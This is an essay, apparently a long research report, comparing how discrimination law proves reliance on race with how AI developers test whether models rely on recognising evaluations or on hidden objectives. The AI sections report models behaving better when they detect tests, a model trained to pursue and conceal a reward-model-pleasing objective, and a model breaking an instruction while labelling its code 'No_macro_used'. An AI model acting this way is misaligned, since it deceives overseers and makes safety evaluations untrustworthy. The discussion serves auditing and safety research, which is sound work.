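Making the group unreadable almost eliminated the gap in decisions but made the gap in error rates six times as large. The alternative in the last column kept error rates similar and hardly affected accuracy, but it left the group partly readable and the decisions unequal.

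The argument is sound, but the gap in error rates grew in only four of the seven data sets. It shrank in the other three, including both X-ray tasks, where probes could still detect the group to some extent. Parikh and colleagues also trained new representations to hide group membership, which is a more drastic change than Karvonen and Marks's edit to a finished model.

Still, Karvonen and Marks's experiment couldn't have revealed this problem, because each résumé appeared under both kinds of name. That made the two groups equally qualified, which they might not be in a real pool of applicants.

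### Does correcting for race count as using it?

Developers sometimes try to equalise decisions by penalising unequal approval rates during training. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested this on networks that classify photographs of celebrities, for instance by whether the person is smiling or attractive. In 71 of 72 combinations of a task and a protected trait, heavier penalties tended to make the trait easier to detect from the network's last layer. In the attractiveness task, a linear probe's accuracy at detecting sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 per cent.

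To find out whether the networks were using this information, the team built a network that openly adjusts for sex. It computes an ordinary score, *f*, and an estimate of the person's sex, *g*, then combines them:

*F* = *f* + *a*₁*g* + *a*₂

With suitable values of *a*₁ and *a*₂, this network imitated a penalised one about as well as a retrained copy did. The team then replaced each person's *g* with a typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30 per cent of decisions, whereas retraining a network from a different random start changed about 7 per cent. They concluded that some penalised networks treat people differently because of sex. The evidence is indirect because they changed *g* in the imitation, not in the original network. When the penalty had little effect on the gap, they couldn't distinguish the changes in decisions from chance.

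Adding a multiple of *g* to the score is equivalent to setting different cut-offs for men and women. A 1991 amendment to US employment law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, even as affirmative action. Lohaus and colleagues therefore think networks that adjust scores this way are likely to be unlawful in many situations in the US. European law allows more room to correct for indirect discrimination.

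A deletion test may not detect this kind of adjustment. Suppose the lender in the earlier example instead used a network that subtracts its race activation from its income activation and approves anyone with a result above 5. White applicants would need an income of $60,000, and Black applicants would need $40,000.

| Network | Delete the difference between the group averages | Delete only the race activation |
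|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | Some decisions change | No decisions change |
| Different cut-offs by race | No decisions change | Some decisions change |

Deleting the difference between the averages moves both activations by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other still gives the same result. The test therefore misses the use of race in the network that adjusts for it and wrongly reports it in the network that ignores race. Deleting only the race activation gives the right answer for both networks, but the auditor can do this only after separating race from income.

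The main reason to count correction as use is that it leaves some people worse off. A white applicant who earns $55,000 would have got the loan if the network had classified them as Black. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably see many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that judges were increasingly rejecting numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose.

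Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, objects that this treats the uncorrected model as neutral, although people chose its data and its target. If those choices disadvantaged Black applicants, correcting them need not deprive white applicants of anything they were entitled to. Kim argues that courts should apply the demanding rules for affirmative action only after deciding that a correction discriminates. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, thinks that voluntary corrections should survive both *Ricci* (the firefighters' case) and the ban on different cut-offs.

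Lohaus and colleagues also suggest a narrow defence for treating two people with the same score differently. This is suspect only if the two are really in the same position, and they may not be if the score came from biased data. For example, if Black applicants who earn $45,000 repay as reliably as white applicants who earn $65,000, the bank could say that different income cut-offs treat equal risks equally.

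Kim's argument is strongest for choices developers make when designing a model, such as replacing a biased target. It is harder to apply to an explicit adjustment for each person's race, which is close to what the 1991 amendment forbids. Kim and Bent wrote before the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023, so a US lender that relied on their arguments now would take a considerable risk.

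Editing along a race direction could count as either using race or hiding it. Karvonen and Marks's edit must measure each candidate's position along that direction before moving it to the midpoint. This measurement probably meets Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use, because it tracks race and substituting another candidate's measurement could change the decision. But if changing the name on a résumé no longer changes the outcome, the edit works much like covering the name. A candidate might lose an interview because of the edit, but only by losing an advantage the employer was never allowed to give.

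If the edit instead judges applicants against the average for their own race, as in the income example, it works like setting a different cut-off for each race. The same formula can do either, depending on whether the researchers computed the direction from people who were otherwise alike or from groups that also differed in qualifications. Karvonen and Marks's edit looks more like covering a name, but they measured only the net gap in interview rates, so some candidates could still be gaining interviews because of their race while equal numbers lose them.

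## How much evidence would show that a system did not rely on something?

A developer who runs every test described so far and finds nothing may want to claim that the model doesn't rely on race. Whether the tests support that claim depends on what "rely" means and how many cases the developer tried. Courts handle this by separating three questions: how race must have contributed to a decision, how sure the judge or jury must be, and which side loses if the evidence is unclear.

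### What kind of contribution counts

The usual standard is but-for cause, which means the decision would have been different without the forbidden consideration. That consideration doesn't have to be the only cause. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a car accident that happens because one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal. Each mistake is a but-for cause. Likewise, an employer can't avoid liability by naming another factor that contributed to the decision.

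A weaker link can be enough in employment cases. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm put off making Ann Hopkins a partner. Some partners had real complaints about how she treated staff, but one also advised her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely". The Supreme Court held that once Hopkins proved that her sex had played a part, the firm had to prove it would have made the same decision anyway.

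Congress went further in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An employer now breaks the law if race, color, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor in a decision, even if there were others. The same-decision defence now only spares the employer from paying damages or giving the claimant the job, and the court can still declare that the employer broke the law. Outside that statute, the Supreme Court has often required but-for cause, as in *Comcast* (2020), under the federal law against race discrimination in contracts.

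Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least 100 points and deducts 5 points from Black applicants. A Black applicant who would have had 102 points gets 97 and is refused, so the deduction is a but-for cause of the refusal. Another Black applicant, who would have had 80 points, gets 75. The bank counted race against this applicant too, but would have refused the loan anyway.

| Legal standard | What someone must prove | Measurement on a model |
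|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | The decision would have been different without the forbidden consideration | Change it in one file and see whether the decision flips |
| Motivating factor | The forbidden consideration counted, whether or not it was decisive | Change it and see whether the score moves |
| Same-decision defence | The defendant would have decided the same way anyway | The defendant reruns the file without it and shows that the decision stands |

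A matched-pair test that records only decisions therefore checks for but-for cause, and it will miss the deduction for the applicant with 75 points. An auditor who can see scores can run a more sensitive test. A court would still have to accept that a weight in a model can be a "motivating" factor, since the word normally describes a person's reasons.

### When two reasons are each enough

Now suppose a bank refuses anyone who is poor or Black. The table shows what happens if an auditor changes one or both of these facts in an applicant's file.

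| Applicant | Decision | After changing race | After changing income | After changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, not poor | Approved | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| White, poor | Refused | Refused | Approved | Refused |
| Black, not poor | Refused | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| Black, poor | Refused | Refused | Refused | Approved |

Changing the poor Black applicant's race would not change the decision, because the bank also refuses poor people, and changing the applicant's income would not change it either, because the bank also refuses Black people. Under a strict but-for test, we would conclude that the bank relied on neither fact, even though its rule uses only those two. Watching the score wouldn't help, because this rule doesn't produce one.

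Lawyers know the problem from cases in which two fires merge and destroy a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. American courts have commonly held a person who started one of the fires liable anyway. Some legal scholars reach this result by counting a fact as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Being Black was enough by itself for a refusal, so race counts as a cause under this test.

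An auditor can apply the same idea by removing the other reason before changing race. In this example, the auditor gives the poor Black applicant a higher income, then runs the file as Black and as white. The decision changes, which exposes the rule. But an auditor of a real model doesn't know what the other reasons are. If a file contains ten other yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations in which to try changing race, and with thirty there are more than a billion.

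Testing many different applicants helps. Suppose a rule refuses anyone who is poor or belongs to one of two racial groups, and half of each group is poor. Changing race then flips the decision for the half of applicants who aren't poor. A large audit would easily catch this rule, but a test of one refused applicant's file could miss it, because a poor applicant would be refused whatever their race.

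### Turning "no difference" into a number

An auditor who finds no difference can still say how large a difference the test might have missed. In the Bank of England mortgage study, Gemma approved only the white name in 12 of 1,500 pairs and only the Black name in 10. If *x* and *y* are these two counts and *n* is the number of pairs, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in approval rates is

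(*x* − *y*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √[*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*] / *n*

This gives a gap of 0.13 percentage points, plus or minus 0.61, so the interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.75. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with a gap of 0.75 points against Black names, which would mean 750 lost loans among 100,000 Black applicants. An auditor would need about 56,000 pairs to narrow the margin to plus or minus 0.1 points.

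The interval describes the net gap, but discrimination law mostly protects individuals. The researchers used the model's most probable answer instead of sampling at random, so in each of the 22 split pairs, changing the name changed the decision. If the names mattered because of race, 22 applicants could complain that race was a but-for cause of the decision against them. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Bostock* when it said that an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine doubles its liability instead of eliminating it.

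The model may instead have been responding to something about particular names that is unrelated to race. An auditor could check by swapping names within each racial group. If those swaps also flipped about 22 decisions in 1,500, there would be little reason to think race explained the original flips.

If the change flips the decision for a proportion *p* of applicants, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So an auditor who sees no flips in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true flip rate is below about 1 per cent. After 1,500 trials without a flip, the limit is 0.2 per cent. Showing that the change affects fewer than one applicant in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a flip.

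These limits apply only to cases like the ones the auditor sampled. Tripathy and Buckmann showed that changing the instructions can greatly change the results, even when the applicants stay much the same. They had a second language model search for instructions that would make Gemma approve fewer applicants with Black names. One successful set was to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including their name and "regional markers", suggested "social credibility". Gemma then approved 37.6 per cent of applicants with white names and 10 per cent of those with Black names, in 500 pairs that the search hadn't used. The best instructions from three other searches produced gaps of about 22, 8 and 2 percentage points. None of the four sets mentioned race. Few lenders would write such instructions, but the results show that an auditor can't assume a narrow interval measured with one prompt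 will hold for another.

### Why a failed significance test proves so little

Auditors often report that they found "no statistically significant difference". This means only that chance could reasonably explain the results, not that there is no difference. Chance can explain larger differences in smaller tests.

Suppose a lender rejects one in ten Black applicants whom it would have approved if they were white, and never does the reverse. An auditor who tests 50 matched pairs should expect the decision to flip in about five, always against the Black applicant. If race made no difference, five flips would all go the same way about 6 per cent of the time, so this result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The auditor needs at least six flips and has a 62 per cent chance of getting fewer. More often than not, the audit would therefore find "no significant difference" despite the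 discrimination.

The 5 per cent threshold also differs from the standard of proof in a civil case, which is that the claim is more likely true than not. The probability of discrimination depends on the other evidence too, so a split of five to nil doesn't mean it is 94 per cent. If there were also a few incriminating emails, a court could reasonably find for the claimant even if the statistics weren't significant at the 5 per cent level.

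Equivalence testing avoids rewarding small samples. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, the largest gap too small to matter, and then has to show that the true gap lies within it. A common method is to check whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval falls inside the tolerance. US drug regulators use this approach to decide whether a generic drug is absorbed like the original, and generally require the interval for the ratio between the two to lie between 80 and 125 per cent.

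For Gemma, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.65 percentage points. The model would pass with a tolerance of 1 point but fail with a tolerance of half a point, so the auditor has to choose the tolerance before seeing the data. With only 50 pairs, the model would almost certainly fail at either tolerance, because the interval would be too wide.

Choosing a tolerance is awkward in law because no statute lets a lender treat even a few applicants worse for their race. The four-fifths rule allows some difference in results, but not disparate treatment. The tolerance is better understood as the limit of what a test can detect. A lender that passes a test with a tolerance of 1 point has shown that any gap is smaller than that, but a claimant who finds one affected borrower can still sue.

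### What New York found about the Apple Card

Official investigations rarely report their findings this way. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar experience. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and made the credit decisions, and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

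The investigators ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. They also read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They found no policy of giving women lower limits, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could explain each decision that customers had complained about, with factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

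This is much better evidence than a few couples' experiences, and it covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. But the department didn't publish the size of any remaining difference between men and women, a confidence interval, or the list of factors it controlled for. It also didn't explain how it knew each applicant's sex, which US lenders generally may not ask about on a credit card application. It had enough data to put a tight limit on any difference. If half of the applicants were women and half of each sex got a card, the margin of error on a simple comparison of approval rates would be about 0.3 percentage points.

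The choice of controls matters because the department warned that credit scores can reflect past discrimination, and comparing people with equal scores can't reveal unfairness in the scores. The report also doesn't describe a search for a model that would have predicted repayment as well with less effect on women, which is the last step of a disparate impact case. So the investigation is good evidence that Goldman Sachs didn't apply different standards to men and women in New York with similar records, but weaker evidence about whether it could have chosen fairer standards.

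### Separating race from party

American courts face an especially hard version of this problem when states redraw electoral districts. Federal courts won't hear complaints that a map favours one party, but a state that sorts voters mainly by race must meet the strictest constitutional test. In South Carolina, at least 90 per cent of Black voters voted for the Democratic presidential candidate in 2020. A map that moves Democrats out of a district will therefore look much like a map that moves Black voters out.

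In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a district that Republican legislators said they had redrawn to make safer for their party. A lower court had found that they aimed to keep the Black share of its voters at about 17 per cent. The Supreme Court reversed that finding by six votes to three. Challengers must show that race was the predominant factor, which is harder than showing that it was a motivating one. Courts must also presume that legislators acted in good faith, so challengers lose if either race or politics could explain the map.

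The Court said that challengers can separate the two explanations by drawing an alternative map that achieves the state's political goal with greater racial balance. One of the challengers' experts had generated 20,000 maps, but none controlled for politics. Because computers make alternative maps easy to produce, the Court told judges to treat a challenger's failure to submit one as an implicit concession that no such map exists. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her *Alexander* dissent that this effectively made an alternative map a requirement, although an earlier decision had called such maps merely an evidentiary tool.

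An alternative map holds the state's permitted political goal constant, much as a matched pair holds an applicant's qualifications constant. If such a map exists, the state could have achieved that goal without producing the same racial pattern. If none exists, politics could explain the state's map, but the mapmaker may still have sorted voters by race to achieve the political goal. The Court accepts that using race as a proxy for political interests counts as a racial motive. Similarly, a lender may not use race to predict default.

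In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025), Texas had redrawn three districts so that each had a Black or Hispanic majority of between 50.2 and 50.5 per cent. According to Kagan's dissent, the challengers' expert generated tens of thousands of maps that favoured Republicans and followed traditional criteria, and none had racial demographics resembling those of the state's map. The lower court found that race had predominated. The Supreme Court let Texas use its map while the case continued, partly because the challengers had produced no viable alternative map that met the state's partisan goals.

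The simulations seem more informative about what the mapmaker did than a single alternative would have been, because thousands of simulated maps show how unusual the actual map would be if nobody had considered race. A single alternative shows only that another choice was possible. But the simulated maps must meet the state's goals as fully as the actual map does, or the difference could come from politics rather than race. An auditor could similarly train many models on a lender's legitimate goal, without racial information, and check whether the lender's decisions are unusual compared with theirs. As we have seen, though, removing racial information from credit data is difficult.

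In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended these demands to claims under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, the main federal statute against racial discrimination in elections. Challengers now need evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The example maps they submit may not use race as a criterion and must meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including protecting particular politicians. Any analysis of how racial groups vote must control for party. According to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, Justice Kagan objected that these requirements exploit the link between race and party and politicians' freedom to draw partisan maps.

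Later cases suggest how hard the requirements are to meet. In June 2026 the Supreme Court issued an emergency order, not a final ruling, that let Alabama use a map a lower court had found intentionally discriminatory (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Alabama to use congressional map favoring Republicans*). In July three judges refused to block a Tennessee map that split Memphis, and its Black population, into three districts. They thought that political motives readily explained the split (Talking Points Memo, *Tennessee Gerrymandering Challenge Fails, Just as Supreme Court Intended*).

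These decisions settled who loses when two explanations fit the same facts. None of them established that the mapmakers ignored race. Similarly, an AI developer who shows that income could account for every refusal might defeat a claimant who has to rule out income, but that evidence doesn't show that the model never used race.

### Who should have to run the tests

The redistricting rules assume that challengers can get the evidence. Census figures and election results are public, and a well-funded group can hire experts to draw maps. But a rejected borrower usually has one refusal letter and no access to the model.

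Fagan argues that claimants should still have to find less discriminatory alternatives, as long as they can get the data to test them. Suppose a bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they have. Both facts predict default only because they reveal who is divorced, and US law bars lenders from discriminating by marital status. Suppose also that applicants' history of military service would predict default just as well and is unrelated to marital status. A claimant with the bank's data could discover this. The bank knows its own model best, but Fagan doubts that anyone could motivate a defendant to do a costly search for evidence against itself, or trust the result.

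That is a good argument for giving claimants data, but it applies less well to proving what an existing model relies on. Searching for a better model is open-ended, while rerunning the existing one with a different name or zip code takes little effort. Only whoever controls the model can run that test or allow someone else to. In *Alexander*, the Supreme Court relied on an old rule that judges may draw an adverse inference when a party fails to produce important evidence it could easily obtain. By the same reasoning, a lender that won't rerun its model should expect a court to assume the results would have been damaging.

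European law has a precedent for opaque systems. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements under a system so unclear that employees couldn't tell how their pay was calculated. The European Court of Justice held that if women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate.

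Moving the burden of proof to the lender has two risks. No lender can prove that its model would never respond to race, so a court that demanded this would in effect ban complicated models. And a lender that chooses its own test cases can choose easy ones.

A court could reduce both risks by dividing the work. The claimant would decide which applicants to sample and which facts to change. The lender would run the model and hand over every score and decision, without having to reveal how the model works. If the change flipped none of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, the court could be 95 per cent confident that it would flip the decision for fewer than about one in a thousand such applicants. The claimant could then use the scores to look for smaller effects, or ask for a second run on applicants with higher incomes, which would reveal a rule that rejects anyone who is poor or Black.

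## Does the lesson carry over to other things an AI should not consider?

AI developers also forbid certain considerations. One is whether the model is being tested. Before releasing a model, a developer puts it in situations where it could do harm and watches what it does. The results are a good guide to real use only if the model would behave the same way when nobody is testing it. Another forbidden consideration is an objective the developer doesn't want the model to pursue, such as getting high marks from whatever grades its answers.

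### Behaving well for the examiner

Fair housing groups would have a similar problem if landlords could recognise their testers. A landlord could show the Black and white testers the same flats but still turn away real Black applicants, and the matched-pair test would not detect the discrimination.

Suppose a model helps with a certain harmful request 2 per cent of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent, a twentieth of the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced some safety test results.

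A model can infer that it is being tested without being told. Test prompts may share tidy formatting, invented company names and convenient coincidences, such as an email mentioning that the system won't log file deletions tonight. Each of these is a permitted feature that can act as a proxy for being in a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use (high proxy capacity), but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour (seemingly low proxy use).

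An input test would check the prompts for such clues. Developers can strip out metadata, invent a realistic user history and vary the wording, but nobody can list every clue. Asking the model whether it has noticed one doesn't solve the problem because, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself suggests a test.

Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested, using a tool that turns the model's activations into short English descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of being evaluated, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company, only 0.3 per cent showed this awareness. This suggests that the simulations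 contained clues, but they also involved much more dramatic situations than ordinary coding, so the model might also suspect a test in a real emergency.

An outcome test would compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. Anthropic came close to this when it reran 9,000 past coding requests from its staff with Claude Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. If the check would have caught any sabotage, the true rate on such requests is probably below about one in 3,000. But few ordinary requests give a model much reason to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of its own tests that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

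In a matched-pair test, researchers would change only whether the prompt looks like an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports such a test on a model trained to produce a marker in response to evaluation-like prompts. Adding a sentence that said the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, and adding one that said it was not nearly eliminated the marker. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can evaluate a model that is already in use. As with names on résumés, the result depends on which sign the researcher changes. Real users also rarely say that they aren't running an evaluation, so saying so could itself look like a sign of one.

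### Weakening the model's sense of being tested

Researchers can steer the model away from its internal representation of being tested instead of rewriting the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence before an inspection. Without steering, the model wrote more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved.

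The researchers selected 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". They made the other four by subtracting the activations for contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a real and a fictional scenario. They then steered the model away from each vector in turn.

| Test | How often the model normally mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour normally | Highest rate of misbehaviour after steering |
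|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Every vector made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots, but only some led to misbehaviour. Ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features, produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the results for the chosen features didn't come only from disturbing the model, but weaker evidence about the four vectors made from contrasting prompts, because the team did not scale those to the same length. The team also chose the steering strength partly to make the effects as large as possible without making the model incoherent.

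Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Even when steered, though, it misbehaved on the honeypots no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11 per cent of the time without steering.

To see whether the features mattered without steering, the team ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot prompt. The features' natural activity predicted which of the responses that didn't mention a test would be misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. This test avoids the problem of steering features to unnatural levels, but the relationship was weak and could partly reflect differences between the prompts.

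Later experiments used gentler steering. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic subtracted vectors at about a tenth of the average activation size and compared the effects with those of vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Subtracting one of the four test-related vectors clearly increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly by making the model more willing to assist misuse.

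The results near zero are hard to interpret because the steering did not remove all of the model's awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning that it was in a test, but its activations still often suggested that it recognised the test. As with incomplete concept erasure, the researchers may not have removed enough of the concept to find out whether the model relied on it.

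The increases are ambiguous too. Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this with real users, and the steering would have removed a useful safeguard. The same prompt can look like both a test and an attempt at misuse, much as an address can reveal both race and income.

### How much of the effect comes from refusal itself?

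In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where a model mentioned being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed thousands of these neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. With 5,000 neurons fixed, the models mentioned being tested in at most 1.4 per cent of responses, compared with 12.6 to 51.8 per cent before.

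The change also made Alibaba's QwQ-32B refuse harmful requests less often, even on questions where the model never mentioned a test. The refusal rate on those questions fell from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent with 30,000 neurons fixed, but only to 54.5 per cent when the same number of random neurons were fixed instead.

To find out why, the team ran 440 questions three times each under three conditions:

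1. The model runs normally.
2. The selected neurons are fixed.
3. The selected neurons are fixed, but the researchers restore the part of each layer's output that pushes towards refusal.

The second and third conditions differ only in that push, so the gap between their refusal rates measures its effect. The team split the remaining change by whether the model had mentioned a test in the first condition.

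| Possible reason for fewer refusals | Share of the decrease |
|---|---|
| The model no longer writes that it is being tested | 4–10% |
| The neurons no longer push directly towards refusal | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness is weaker, or something else inside the model changed | 39–47% |

About half of the decrease therefore came from removing a push towards refusal. A researcher who saw only the total could easily have thought the whole decrease happened because the model no longer recognised a test.

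This half is less clearly unrelated to test awareness. If a neuron activates because the prompt looks like a test, and then pushes the model to refuse, the model is relying directly on the forbidden consideration. If the neuron responds to harmful requests in general, the push is legitimate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons they studied may represent several things, so the experiment can't settle which explanation is right. They also did this analysis on only one model.

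Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts from an early version. In some, the model behaved well and didn't mention being tested, though its activations suggested that it recognised the test. In others, it seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. Most of these transcripts had already been flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is. But effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average, as they do under the bank's masked rule.

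### Searching for an objective nobody has named

Investigators checking for test awareness at least know what they are looking for. In a harder case, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. It also began to exploit the other five, which appeared only in the documents. This suggests it had learned a general objective, not just 47 separate behaviors. The researchers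 also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Chocolate is a permitted ingredient, and a recipe that contains it doesn't look suspicious. The forbidden consideration is what a reward model would prefer, and chocolate is a proxy for it. The tests from discrimination law could then look like this:

| Test | What an auditor could do | Was it tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Input test | Search the training data for material about reward models | Yes, and the data contained the fictional documents |
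| Outcome test | Check whether the model's answers have odd features more often than an ordinary model's | Partly, by looking for strange behaviour in conversations |
| Matched-pair test | Train two copies of the model, and give only one of them documents about an invented bias | Not in this form, but the five biases that the model had only read about provide similar evidence |
| Mechanism test | Look for internal features that represent reward models and their biases | Yes, with sparse autoencoders |

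Three teams had the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to draw the objective out. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The result fits the idea that deeper access helps, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, the chance of it being the team with the least access would be one in four. The experiment also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

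The documents explained to these teams in plain English why a set of seemingly unrelated choices belonged together, much as the Federal Housing Administration's manual did for historians of redlining. But a real model could acquire an unwanted objective from millions of small rewards, without any document that describes it.

In a later study of eight auditing techniques, the researchers found that the model revealed more when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide its objective only in the assistant's replies. So prompts and answers alone can sometimes expose a hidden objective, though an auditor can't count on every model having this weakness.

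Developers also find signs of unwanted objectives that nobody planted. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros, a kind of small program. It used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". Its activations suggested that it was reasoning about a grader, although its text never mentioned one. The false label is good evidence that something was wrong, but Anthropic didn't test whether reasoning about a grader caused the model to add it.

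### Without a list or labels

The comparison with law becomes weaker when an auditor has to say what is forbidden. Statutes name race and sex, and US mortgage lenders record applicants' race. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, nobody had told the four teams what the objective was. Datta and colleagues needed data on the forbidden consideration before they could search for proxy use.

Even test awareness has no reliable labels. A developer knows which prompts are tests, but needs to know which ones the model takes to be tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, a probe designed to measure this agreed only weakly with a tool that describes the model's activations in English. Regulators who estimate race from surnames and addresses can check their method on people whose race they know, but developers have no comparable record of what a model recognises.

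Developers often use other models to supply the missing labels. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluating models come from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

"Being tested" may also be more than one concept. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test of ability from recognising a test of safety. A model may try to be as helpful as possible when it identifies a prompt as an ability test, but refuse when it identifies one as a safety test. Steering a model away from both concepts at once could hide the effect of each.

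Developers may not want a model to ignore such facts completely, either. A lender can do its job without considering race, but a model that helps a programmer write fake customer records has to understand that the records are fake, and a model that guards against fraud should notice when a story doesn't make sense. Developers want to forbid some uses of this knowledge and allow others, and no legislature has decided which uses to forbid.

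### A decision-maker that can be rerun and opened

Auditors of models also have advantages that employment lawyers lack. Anthropic could run the same honeypot ten times, whereas a loan officer can't forget an application and decide it again. Anthropic could also compare versions from different stages of training. The same steering increased misbehaviour more in an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the final one. Anthropic took this as a sign that later training had improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

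Rerunning a model with a changed input works better for detecting the use of race than for detecting test awareness. An auditor can change the applicant's name in a file, but any prompt the auditor writes for a test is part of a test, so the auditor can only disguise it. Replaying real requests helps, but a developer can't reasonably wait for real users to create every dangerous situation it needs to check.

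Steering and erasure, which work on the model's internals, have the same limits here. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards awareness made models mention tests more often, but the effect varied in size between models, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. A developer could instead train a model to stop mentioning tests, but that might only hide the awareness, as happened with shortcuts in the small training run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report.

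### Whose intention would count?

On the intentional account, a criterion is a proxy only if someone chose it in order to reach the forbidden group. Marks and colleagues clearly intended the model in their experiment to please reward models. But nobody at Anthropic is known to have wanted Claude to behave better in tests than in real use. If only people's intentions count, the tidy formatting of a test prompt is not a proxy, however strongly the model responds to it.

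The answer could be different if a model can have intentions of its own. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many philosophical accounts of belief and desire apply to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. These agents store their plans and goals as English sentences, which help determine what they do next. The paper acknowledges that some philosophers would disagree because the agents' internal workings differ so much from ours.

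Some experimental evidence also supports this side. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether they could predict a model's outputs by inferring an underlying belief. This worked better for more capable models, and they concluded that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. But a description can be useful for prediction without settling whether the model intends anything.

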